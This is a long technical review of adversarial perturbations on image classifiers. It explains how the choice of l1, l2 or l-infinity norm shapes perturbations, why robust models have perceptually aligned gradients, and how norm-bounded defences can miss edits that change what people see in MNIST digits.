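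Repeated steps matter more under l1. An attack that changed only two dozen values at each step would progress slowly, and attackers usually allow a hundred steps or fewer. Croce and Hein's attack, l1-APGD, begins by changing a fifth of all values at once, then changes fewer per step as it approaches a solution. Near the end, a step changes about as many values as their calculation predicts.

Boreiko and colleagues use a different method, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, for p above 1. At each step it computes the best perturbation for the current gradient and moves the image partway towards it. The result is a weighted average of the perturbations computed at all the steps. If these concentrate on different pixels, the average is less concentrated than any one of them.

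### Where the changes fall in photographs

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) compared two attacks on three networks that classify ImageNet photographs. One was the fast gradient sign method. The other followed the optimisation approach of Szegedy and colleagues but, according to the appendix, minimised the perturbation's l1 length instead of its l2 length. The sign-based perturbations covered the photographs evenly, while the l1-minimising ones were concentrated on the object.

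By their estimates, a perturbation from the sign-based attack becomes slightly visible when the average and largest changes are both about 15. For the l1-minimising attack, the average at that point is also about 15, but the largest change is about 100. Each attack also did more damage than the other when the budget was set in its own norm, as the theory predicts.

The l1-minimising perturbations were still far less concentrated than the linear solution, which would change only the most influential pixels. The optimiser may be responsible, because it builds its steps from gradients and its perturbations therefore probably keep some of the proportional shape that is best for l2.

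Luo and colleagues then split the perturbations in two with a hand-drawn box around each object. When they applied only the part inside the box, accuracy fell almost as much as with the whole perturbation. The part outside lowered accuracy much less, and the difference was about 40 percentage points for the l1-minimising attack on one network. They report the same pattern for the sign-based attack. Its changes are the same size everywhere, but their effects differ because each pixel contributes ε × |gᵢ| to the gain. The boxes may also cover a large part of many photographs, which would account for some of the difference.

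The linear estimate was reasonably accurate close to the original image. Luo and colleagues found that the score of the correct class changed at a nearly steady rate for small perturbations along the attack's direction, then levelled off for larger ones.

Boreiko and colleagues compared three values of p on a robust ImageNet model. They wanted to show what would make the model classify an image differently, rather than to fool it, so they maximised the probability of a chosen class. With p = 1, the perturbations changed single pixels to extreme, unnatural colours. With p = 1.5, they stayed mostly on the object, and with p = 2 they spread into the background. This order follows from the exponents. At p = 1.5, a background pixel with a tenth of the influence of an object pixel gets a hundredth of the change, compared with a tenth at p = 2.

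### Sparsity between p = 1 and p = 2

Duhme and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how p affects the perturbation's shape. They attacked nine architectures on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, flowers and German traffic signs), varying p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. Because equal budgets are not comparable across norms, they chose a budget for each combination of model, dataset and p at which the attack cut the model's accuracy to a third of its usual value.

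They measured sparsity with the Hoyer measure, a rescaled version of effective support, and the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They measured smoothness, or how similarly neighbouring pixels change, in three ways. One was to blur the perturbation and check how much it changed.

The formula predicts that perturbations become steadily sparser as p falls towards 1. Measured sparsity rose as p fell from 2, most steeply between 1.8 and 1.4, but it peaked near 1.3. For adversarially trained models, this peak was the highest value in the whole range. Smoothness increased with p up to about 1.4 and then levelled off.

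Duhme and colleagues attribute the missing rise towards p = 1 mainly to a change of algorithm. They used l1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe from p = 1.01 upwards, and for most models l1-APGD changed more of the image than Auto-Frank-Wolfe did at 1.01. This change explains a jump between 1 and 1.01, but it can't fully explain a peak at 1.3, because Auto-Frank-Wolfe produced the perturbations on both sides of that peak. The pixel range and the averaging over steps may both contribute, since each spreads out perturbations that would otherwise be very concentrated. The peak is therefore better evidence about these attacks than about the true optimum for each norm.

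To find the best balance between sparsity and smoothness, Duhme and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and looked for the p at which the lowest of them was as high as possible. They didn't ask viewers which perturbations were harder to see. The best p was close to 1.3 for convolutional networks. For transformers, a newer type of architecture, it varied more but was usually 1.4 to 1.5.

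Duhme and colleagues found that after adversarial training on perturbations with p drawn at random between 1 and 2, attacks with p near 1 had to change almost the whole image to bring accuracy down to a third. They conclude that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks. Some of the spread may come from larger budgets, though. A more robust model takes a larger budget to fool, and once the most influential pixels can't change any further, any extra budget has to go to other pixels.

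### How much concentration l1 attacks need

The l1 solution puts as much change as possible into the most influential pixels, but an attack may not need the best solution to succeed. In the four-pixel example, the best perturbation with an l1 budget of 1 gains 4. If no pixel may change by more than 0.5, the best perturbation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and gains 3. With a cap of 0.25, it is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and gains 2. How much a cap reduces the gain depends on how quickly the gradient's entries shrink after the largest ones. In an image with thousands of values, the hundredth most influential may matter nearly as much as the tenth, in which case a cap reduces the gain only slightly.

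The results of Shirian and colleagues fit this account for ordinary models. Using l1 budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet, they looked for the tightest cap under which an attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. This cap ranged from 2/255 to 32/255, depending on the attack, dataset and model, and typically made the largest change to any value about 80% smaller.

Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped perturbations with the same actual l1 length, so that a capped attack could not look more spread out only because it used less of its budget. With l1-APGD on an ordinary ImageNet network, the cap reduced the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the median effective support from 215 to 1,770. Even with the cap, the median effective support was only about 1% of the values in a photograph of the usual size.

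The attack has to apply the cap during its search. On CIFAR-10, l1-APGD succeeded on 92% of images when it searched under a cap of 16/255, but on only 47% when Shirian and colleagues clipped its finished perturbations to the same cap. For another attack, FMN, the figures were 92% and 4%. Clipping discards part of the perturbation, whereas a search under the cap can use that part of the budget to change other pixels.

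Some results reflect the search more than the norm. On an ImageNet transformer, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed many that would have worked.

Results were less predictable on adversarially trained models. On one trained against l1 attacks, l1-APGD kept 97% of its success under a cap of 32/255. On two transformers trained against l-infinity attacks, it kept less than 95% under every cap Shirian and colleagues tried, even the loosest, 64/255. But SLIDE, another l1 attack, kept at least 95% of its success under a cap of 64/255 on one of these transformers and 4/255 on the other.

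## When an l2 attack follows the strokes, and when it does not

An l2 perturbation is a scaled copy of the input gradient, so it erases a stroke only if the gradient is concentrated on that stroke. This is true for a few simple classifiers but not for most ordinary neural networks, where an l2 attack usually leaves the same digit with a little noise on it.

### A classifier built from average digits

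A simple classifier for fives and sixes averages the training images of each digit pixel by pixel, then labels a new image by whichever average is nearer in l2. Its score is the squared distance from the average five minus the squared distance from the average six. The squared pixel values cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Each pixel's weight is twice the difference between the two averages at that pixel, so the gradient is the same for every image.

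An l2 attack on a six therefore moves the image in the direction from the average six to the average five. It darkens the pixels where sixes usually have ink and fives don't, especially along the stroke that closes the loop, and brightens those where fives usually have ink instead.

People write at different sizes and slants, so real averages are blurred and differ slightly almost everywhere. Suppose the average five and the average six differ by 0.5 at the eight pixels of the closing stroke and by 0.05 at 400 other pixels, and the attacker starts from the average six. The shortest l2 perturbation that reaches the boundary between the classes goes halfway to the average five. It has a length of 0.87, darkens the stroke by 0.25 and changes each of the other 400 pixels by 0.025. Doubling this perturbation turns the average six into the average five.

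An l-infinity attack changes all 408 pixels by the same amount and reaches the boundary when that amount is only 0.0625. The stroke loses very little brightness, and 83% of the gain comes from the 400 pixels outside it.

### Why ordinary networks use other pixels

The most accurate classifier takes into account how much each pixel varies within a class, which the average-digit classifier ignores. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses two classes whose images are normally distributed around their averages. If the pixels vary independently, the best weight for each pixel is the difference between the two averages at that pixel, divided by the pixel's variance.

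Suppose the class averages are +1 and −1 at one pixel, with a variance of 1, and +0.2 and −0.2 at a second pixel, with a variance of 0.01. The best weight for the second pixel is 20 times the best weight for the first. An l2 attack therefore changes the second pixel 20 times as much as the first, although the class averages differ five times as much at the first.

Many weak clues can also outweigh a strong one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task with one feature that matches the class 95% of the time and many features that are only slightly better than chance. Suppose there are 784 weak features, one for each pixel of a digit image, and each has a mean of +0.107 or −0.107, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one of them matches the class about 54% of the time. The average of all 784 has a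 standard deviation of only 1/28, or 0.036, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

A classifier trained for accuracy will use the weak features, and an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.214 can reverse them all. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and keeps all of it against any l-infinity budget below 1.

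They found the same pattern in real digits. They trained two linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially with an l-infinity budget of 0.2. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Under attack, the ordinary classifier was right on 15% of the test digits and the robust one on 75%. (The same table gives the robust classifier an accuracy of 70% without any attack. That must be a slip, because an attacker can always choose to change nothing.)

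Photographs contain weak clues of this kind too. Ilyas and colleagues added small perturbations to the CIFAR-10 training images so that an ordinary network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled the images to match. A picture of a dog might carry the label "cat", and to a person the whole dataset looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

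With random new labels, the network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. Some visible information may have leaked into the random labels, so a second version is more convincing. In that version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in the training images pointed to the wrong answer. The network still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs, although people don't notice them. This need not be true of all adversarial perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher, Nakkiran, constructed perturbations that contained nothing a network could use to learn to classify.

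### Recognisable features in averaged perturbations

The gradients of ordinary networks look like noise, but they partly contain the shapes of objects. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* by averaging perturbations from attacks on 270 ImageNet networks. For each photograph, they attacked every network with ten slightly noisy copies and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. The averages showed the outline of the object, such as a shark or a frog, as a negative. Adding this negative to the photograph lowers the object's contrast.

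Averaging works because part of the gradient is shared across networks and the rest varies. Suppose each perturbation consists of a shared pattern of length 1 and independent noise of length 10. The noise hides the pattern in any single perturbation. Averaging 270 of them divides the length of the noise by √270, or about 16, so the noise falls to about 0.6 while the pattern stays at 1 and stands out.

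Menn and colleagues tested this on people. They inverted the averaged perturbations, rescaled them to the brightness and contrast of ordinary photographs, and asked viewers to match each with one of 20 classes. They divided the 200 perturbations among four groups of twelve viewers. After the researchers dropped the best and worst scores in each group, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. They didn't show viewers the perturbations from single networks, but used a neural network as a substitute for human viewers. It classified 5.5% of those perturbations correctly, compared with 56% of the averaged ones.

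The perturbations in the viewer test came from an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, which has an l-infinity limit. Spread-out perturbations can therefore also contain object shapes. The shapes are in the pattern of signs, which agree across networks more often on the object than elsewhere.

Perturbing the object also lowered accuracy more than perturbing the background. Menn and colleagues traced each object's exact outline, set every value of the averaged perturbation to plus or minus 0.02, and applied only the part inside or only the part outside the outline. The average accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8% to 32–37% with the inside part and to 61–69% with the outside part. Luo and colleagues had found the same with looser, hand-drawn boxes. In Menn and colleagues' test, the objects covered less area than the backgrounds, so size cannot explain the difference.

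Handwritten digits needed less averaging. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises l2 length, a test network recognised the original digit in 46% of the perturbations computed from a single ordinary network. Averaging over 100 networks left this figure almost unchanged, at 44%. For DeepFool, another attack designed to find a short l2 perturbation, averaging raised the figure from 17% to 68%. So some l2 perturbations of ordinary digit networks partly follow the strokes, as in the example from Lyu and colleagues. But at the length needed to fool the network, they are too faint to change the digit.

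### The shortest perturbations for six digit classifiers

Schott and colleagues compared most directly how the classifier affects the look of an l2 perturbation. They attacked six MNIST classifiers, all with at least 96.9% accuracy on unperturbed digits. For every image they ran many attacks and kept the shortest perturbation found. The table gives the median lengths and their own description of the l2 perturbations. They did not test how viewers saw the images.

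| Classifier | l2 | l-infinity | l0 | Appearance of the shortest l2 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 | almost invisible |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 | almost invisible |
| Network adversarially trained in l-infinity | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 | clearly visible, little meaning |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 | some blends of two digits |
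| ABS | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 | visible, often meaningful |
| ABS with rounding | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 | visible, often meaningful |

The adversarially trained network is the one that Mądry and colleagues had published. The perturbations that fool it have almost the same median l2 length as those that fool the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, but the two sets of perturbations look different. The nearest-neighbour classifier is closely related to the average-digit classifier. To turn a six into a five, the attacker has to bring the image nearer to some stored five than to any stored six, and the direct way is to add the difference between two actual digits, which can produce a blend of the two. The adversarially trained network has no such constraint on its gradient, and its perturbations are visible marks that don't belong to any digit.

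ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", is the generative model that Schott and colleagues proposed. It has ten networks, one for each digit, and each can generate many versions of its digit from a short list of numbers. To classify an image, ABS searches for the best-matching version of each digit by trying 8,000 random lists and improving the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. A digit's score decreases as the squared l2 distance between the generated version and the image grows, and as the list of numbers becomes more unusual. ABS picks the digit with the highest score.

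When ABS compares a five with a six, its score formula makes the gradient of the score difference proportional to the best-matching five minus the best-matching six. The average-digit classifier has a similar gradient, but ABS draws both digits to fit the handwriting in the image, so they are sharp and agree wherever the image could be either. Their difference is mainly the closing stroke, so an l2 attack on ABS has to change the features that separate the two digits. Under l2 attacks with a budget of 1.5, ABS kept 80% of its accuracy, against 35% for the adversarially trained network and 8% for the ordinary one.

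The same design leaves ABS weak against l-infinity attacks, and its accuracy was 8% with a budget of 0.3. Small changes to all 784 pixels add up to a large squared distance, as they do for the average-digit classifier. A change of 0.23 to every pixel, the l-infinity median for ABS, can have an l2 length of up to 6.4. Rounding the pixels first raised the l-infinity median to 0.44 but lowered the l2 median to 1.3, for the same reason as in the ordinary network.

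All these medians are upper limits, since a better attack could find shorter perturbations. This matters particularly for ABS, because its search at test time prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage. They wrote one attack specifically for ABS, which repeatedly moves the image a little towards the best drawing of another digit, and released the trained model so that others could attack it too.

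They also derived a guarantee that doesn't depend on any attack. An l2 perturbation must have a length of at least 0.69, on average, to change ABS's classification, provided its search finds the best drawing each time. Meaningless perturbations could still exist between 0.69 and the lengths of the perturbations they found. The method was also hard to extend to photographs, and a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy on unperturbed images.

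### The digits that seemed to need redrawing

The adversarially trained network had looked far more robust in l2 a year earlier. Mądry and colleagues had trained it with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, then attacked it with PGD under l2 budgets. Accuracy remained fairly high even at a budget of 4.5. The perturbations in their printed examples had a length of only 4, and they thought people would misread those images too. According to Schott and colleagues, the plot by Mądry and colleagues implied a median adversarial perturbation longer than 5, enough to switch about as many pixels as the label-changing edits of Tramèr and colleagues. An l2 attacker therefore seemed to need to redraw the digit to fool this network.

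The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, found perturbations with a median length of 1.4. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those after which the label is still wrong. In the same comparison, the median was 4.8 for the l2 version of PGD and 9.0 for DeepFool, both of which use gradients.

The difference probably comes from how the network learned to resist l-infinity attacks. Its first layer contains 32 filters, which normally combine neighbouring pixels. Mądry and colleagues found that the network used only three, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter takes one pixel value x and returns αx − β if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. With α = 2 and β = 1, the output is 0 for every pixel below 0.5, so an attacker who brightens a background pixel to 0.3 has no effect.

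The filter is also flat at dark background pixels, so the input gradient there is 0. An attack that follows the gradient therefore gets no signal to brighten them, even if a slightly larger change would cross the threshold and alter the answer. An l2 budget allows a few such large changes, and the Boundary Attack can find them because it uses only the network's predicted label. The l0 results fit this account, since changing four pixels was typically enough to fool the network, fewer than for an ordinary one. The attacks used in training could change each pixel by at most 0.3, so they could not have included a fully switched pixel.

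Rounding shows the effect of hidden gradients more clearly, since a rounded pixel changes value only at the threshold. Schott and colleagues attacked the ordinary network with its input pixels rounded, and first estimated the gradients by changing each pixel slightly and measuring the effect. The l2 version of PGD then failed on at least half the images, however long the perturbation was allowed to be. When they computed the gradients as if the rounding step passed changes straight through, the same attack had a median perturbation length of 1.0.

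Thresholds don't explain everything about the adversarially trained network. Mądry and colleagues tried to build its thresholding filters and other unusual features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled that network on every test image.

The correction also changes what one can infer from a perturbed digit that looks like another digit. The perturbations of length 4 showed where the gradient led from those images, but much shorter ones, measured in the same norm, also fooled the network and mean nothing to people.

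### Gradients that resemble objects

Large gradient-guided perturbations computed on robust models often make an image look like another class. Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks adversarially trained in l2 or l-infinity, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The input gradients of the ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the robust networks followed edges and other visible features of the pictures, even though the gradients were only clipped and rescaled for display.

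They then ran PGD with l2 budgets much larger than those used in training: 4 for MNIST, 4.7 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet. Attacks on the ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original pictures. Attacks on both kinds of robust network produced pictures that often looked like members of another class. Training in l-infinity is therefore enough to make an l2 attack produce semantic changes. The digit network had the same design and training budget as the one that the Boundary Attack defeated with meaningless perturbations, so the two findings are compatible. Large l-infinity attacks on the robust networks produced similar pictures, so a perturbation can be both spread out and semantic if the signs of the gradient form a coherent picture.

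Budgets of this size can change the true label. The 4.7 for CIFAR-10, for example, is nearly enough to paint over a small object.

Randomized smoothing, like adversarial training, can produce such gradients. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs for them. The averaged classifier is robust in l2, and its gradient is an average over nearby images. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) changed images to maximise this classifier's score for a chosen class within an l2 budget of 40. The images came to resemble that class, as they did for an adversarially trained network.

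When the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for each value, the attack tended to paint one coherent object, while at 0.25 it scattered pieces of the object over the picture. Even the better pictures often lacked overall coherence. One meant to show a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

These gradients are known as perceptually aligned gradients. The early evidence for them was mostly pictures that researchers had inspected by eye. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed this out and called for a formal study of how well robust models agree with people.

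### Why robust training produces them

Part of the explanation is that an attacker's gain grows with the gradient's l2 length in an l2 attack and its l1 length in an l-infinity attack. Adversarial training therefore penalizes long gradients, so the network responds only to pixels that help classification enough to outweigh the penalty.

The l2 and l1 penalties act somewhat differently. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in a stroke always have the same value. A linear classifier can give them weights of 2 and 0, or of 1 and 1, with the same result on every training image. The l2 lengths of these weights are 2 and 1.41, so l2 training favours the even split and the gradient covers the whole stroke. Menn and colleagues use this argument to explain why robust gradients show more complete shapes. The l1 lengths are both 2, so l-infinity training favours neither. But it removes weak weights altogether,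 because each pixel has to contribute more than an attacker can take away by shifting it by ε. The linear classifier for fives and sevens lost its weak weights in this way, and the first-layer filters of Mądry and colleagues' network were just as sparse.

Ilyas and colleagues derived the effect of l2 training for their two bell-shaped classes. The robust classifier learns the correct averages but overestimates every pixel's variance, which matters most for the pixels that vary least. The exact formula is complicated, but adding 1 to each variance illustrates the effect. In the two-pixel example, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become 2 and 1.01, and the weights change from 1 and 20 to 0.5 and 0.2. The pixel where the classes differ more now has the larger weight. As the added variance grows, the gradient turns towards the plain difference between the averages, which is the gradient of the average-digit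 classifier. Their theorem compares the worst cases over all possible class averages, so there may be no improvement for some pairs of classes.

Real images have more structure than bell-shaped clouds. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) assume that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible combinations of pixel values. Thinning a pen stroke moves a digit along the surface, to another digit that someone might have written, while adding random specks moves it off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if its output changes less under noise that moves an image off the surface than under noise that moves it along the surface.

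For very small noise, this property is the same as having a gradient that lies along the surface. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the mean squared change in the output is σ² times the squared l2 length of the gradient. The off-surface part of the noise contributes σ² times the squared length of the off-surface part of the gradient, so its share of the total is the fraction of the squared gradient that points off the surface. The equivalence is exact in the limit as σ goes to zero, but it doesn't explain why robust training should shrink this fraction, since the penalty treats all directions alike.

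Srinivas and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the rest of the training objective affects the two parts of the gradient differently. All the training images lie on the surface, and the network cannot tell the classes apart without some gradient along it. Shrinking that part therefore raises the loss on the training images, while shrinking the off-surface part does not.

They tested it by training CIFAR-10 networks with three methods, at many strengths of robustness. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. As the robustness term grew, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell steadily while sensitivity to noise along the surface stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface and accuracy fell too.

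One study compared each network's gradient with that of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to measure what had been judged by eye. The diffusion model's gradient gives the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. Similarity between the two gradients rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined, so a larger training budget doesn't always make the gradient more object-like. The similarity score came from another neural network that matches human judgements fairly well, so the study tested what people see only indirectly.

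The relation between robustness and perceptually aligned gradients may run in both directions. Srinivas and colleagues cite a finding by Ganz, Kawar and Elad that training a network to have such gradients also makes it more robust.

A robust model whose gradients look like objects near ordinary photographs may still disagree with people about less ordinary pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed. For example, one model might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

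Each of four models matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures made to expose that model, which is no better than a coin toss. The majority vote of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. Part of the gap comes from searching for pictures on which a particular model disagrees with people, since the same four models matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures made to expose other models. Among 17 further robust models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

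Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a model only within small balls around natural images, and their pictures lay outside those balls. All their models were trained in l-infinity with a budget of 4/255, so the result may not hold for l2 training. They suggest generative classifiers as a possible remedy, because in earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 these predicted human judgements better than purely discriminative classifiers. Nobody has yet tested whether this holds for pictures like theirs at ImageNet scale.

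## Perturbations that change what the picture shows

A robust model can classify images differently from people even within its perturbation budget. Standard robustness tests can't reveal this because they compare each prediction with the original image's label. If an attacker alters a six so that people see a five, the model passes the test by still classifying it as a six.

### Sensitivity and invariance examples

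Tramèr and colleagues distinguish this kind of mistake from ordinary adversarial examples using a labelling oracle O, an imaginary function that returns the true label of any image, or a "garbage" label if people could not name the image. In experiments, a group of people provides these labels. Suppose a classifier f labels an image x correctly, so that f(x) = O(x), and let x* be a perturbed version of x with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

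- x* is a sensitivity example if f(x*) ≠ f(x) although O(x*) = O(x).
- x* is an invariance example if f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is not the garbage label.

Their formal definition of a sensitivity example requires only that the model's answer changes and that the perturbation stays within the budget. It assumes that the oracle's label stays the same, O(x*) = O(x), because an attack program has no oracle to consult.

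The second definition also needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the image. Without one, the attacker could replace a three that the model labels correctly with any eight that the model mistakes for a three. Jacobsen and colleagues set no such limit in 2019, and their definition also covered pairs of images that produce identical activations in a hidden layer of the network.

Removing one kind of mistake can leave the other in place. A classifier that answers "six" to everything has no sensitivity examples, but it is wrong when someone turns a six into another digit. Jacobsen and colleagues also built a less extreme case, in which a classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 1.3. Their classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It still gets nearly 100% of ordinary test points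 right, because ten coordinates usually contribute little to the distance.

From a point on the outer sphere, an attacker can shift length from the coordinates that the classifier uses to the ten that it ignores. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now places it on the inner one, which makes it a sensitivity example. From a point on the inner sphere, the attacker can lengthen the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still places it on the inner sphere, which makes it an invariance example. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so a tester who tried only one would find no adversarial examples for half the points.

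### Why no single budget works

Tramèr and colleagues argue that if a norm-bounded defence uses a distance that doesn't match how people name images, reducing one kind of mistake must increase the other.

1. Each image x has a smallest perturbation that changes its true label to another class. Call its length ε*(x).
2. If the distance does not match human naming at x, some image with the same label as x lies farther away than ε*(x).
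3. With a budget below ε*(x), a model can be robust within the budget and still misclassify that farther image.
4. With a budget of ε*(x) or more, a model that is robust at x must give its original answer to the nearest relabelled image as well, and there the answer is wrong.

Erasing the eight-pixel closing stroke of the six turns it into a five. This change has an l2 length of 2.83, so ε* for the six is at most 2.83. The faded six, made by changing every pixel by 0.3, is 8.4 away from the original. A model that is robust up to a length of 2 may fail on the faded six, and one that is robust up to 3 will classify the five as a six.

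The mistake in step 4 is certain, but the one in step 3 is only possible, because a model can be right far outside the budget its trainer chose. People can read both the faded six and the new five. The argument therefore shows a limit of robustness guarantees within a ball, but it doesn't rule out a classifier that avoids both mistakes.

The length ε* also varies from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to convert into each other than other pairs, so a budget that suits one image may be too large for another. Giving each image its own budget would avoid the mistake in step 4 but not the one in step 3.

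A distance that matched human naming perfectly would remove the conflict, but building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Nearest-neighbour lookup turns such a distance into a classifier, and Tramèr and colleagues also prove the reverse. With a perfect classifier, the distance between two images can be set to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't. This distance matches human naming exactly, but computing it requires the classifier. The result applies only to a perfect match, so it doesn't show how much an imperfect distance could improve on l2.

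### Turning an eight into a three

To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues needed small perturbations that change what people read. They chose MNIST because in 2020 it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist large perturbations. Their search for perturbations didn't use any classifier. Human labels are expensive, so they made one set of images and tested every model on it.

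The l0 search starts from a test digit, say an eight. The program takes the training images of all other digits and makes many variants of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. It then picks the variant that differs from the eight in the fewest pixels, in this case a three. Many of the differing pixels are irrelevant to the change from eight to three, so the program groups them into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. An image generator trained on digits estimates how plausible each result is as a member of its class. In the printed example, only one of the three clusters was needed to change the digit. Removing unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average, to a median of 25 among the successful edits.

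The l-infinity search is simpler. Tramèr and colleagues specified which digits each digit should be turned into, such as a 7 or a 4 for every 1. The program finds the variant of the target digit closest to the original image and moves each pixel towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

With an l-infinity limit of 0.4, the old ink can fall to 0.6 and a new stroke can rise to 0.4, so the new strokes can be two-thirds as bright as what remains of the old ones. Ink that both digits share stays at full brightness. Some conversions need no erasing. To turn a one into a seven, it may be enough to draw a grey bar at the top, and a bar of 20 pixels at 0.4 has an l2 length of only 1.8. Such a perturbation is semantic and also concentrated, although it obeys an l-infinity limit. The limit caps the change to each pixel, and an attacker who wants to mislead people has no reason to change the empty corners of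 the picture.

One of the researchers also edited 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget, trying to change what each digit appeared to be.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each. Half were ordinary MNIST digits and half were drawn at random from the altered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a digit other than the original. People all gave the same label to 98 out of 100 ordinary digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

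| Altered images | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| l0, automated | 55% |
| l-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a budget of 0.4, a person with an editor succeeded more than twice as often as the automated search, so the search missed most of the changes the budget allows. At 0.3 the two were close, and even the person changed only about a quarter of the digits. With that budget, old ink keeps a brightness of at least 0.7 and new ink reaches at most 0.3, so the original digit probably remains dominant in most cases.

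The counts behind the 55% are inconsistent. Tramèr and colleagues report that, of 100 l0 images, 55 got a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 had no agreement, which adds up to 107. In the earlier version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues gave 48, 34 and 18 in the text but 55% in the table. For l-infinity at 0.3, they gave 14 images in the text but 21% in the table. Most likely the lower figures apply the 70% rule and the higher ones count every image whose most common label was new. If so, about half of the l0 edits and a seventh of the automated l-infinity edits at 0.3 met the 70% rule.

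### What the models answered

Tramèr and colleagues ran six classifiers on the automatically edited images that had changed people's labels, and recorded how often each classifier agreed with the new label. All six agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. An asterisk marks edits outside the kind or size of perturbation that the model was meant to resist.

| Classifier | l0 | l-infinity 0.3 | l-infinity 0.4 |
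|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse-Fourier defence against l0 attacks | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| ABS with rounding | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarially trained, l2 length 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

ABS with rounding kept 60% accuracy under l-infinity attacks of size 0.4 by the usual measure. But on edits of the same size that change the digit, its labels matched people's 8% of the time. The rounding restores the original digit in both cases, which is correct only when people still see that digit.

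Agreement is lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 for every classifier because, among edits that change what people read, smaller ones are less likely to change the model's answer too. This makes the smaller edits better invariance examples.

The samples are small. The 33% for the ordinary network at 0.3 is 7 of 21 images. The comparison also depends on which ordinary network is used. In the 2019 version, the robust models had the same l0 figures as in the table, but the undefended baseline agreed with people on only 54% of the l0 images, slightly fewer than ABS, and on none of the l-infinity images.

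A second experiment is more convincing because it changes only the training budget. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of one design against l-infinity attacks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and others against l1 attacks with budgets from 0 to 15. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even budgets below 0.1, which are too small to produce any of these altered digits, lowered agreement compared with no adversarial training.

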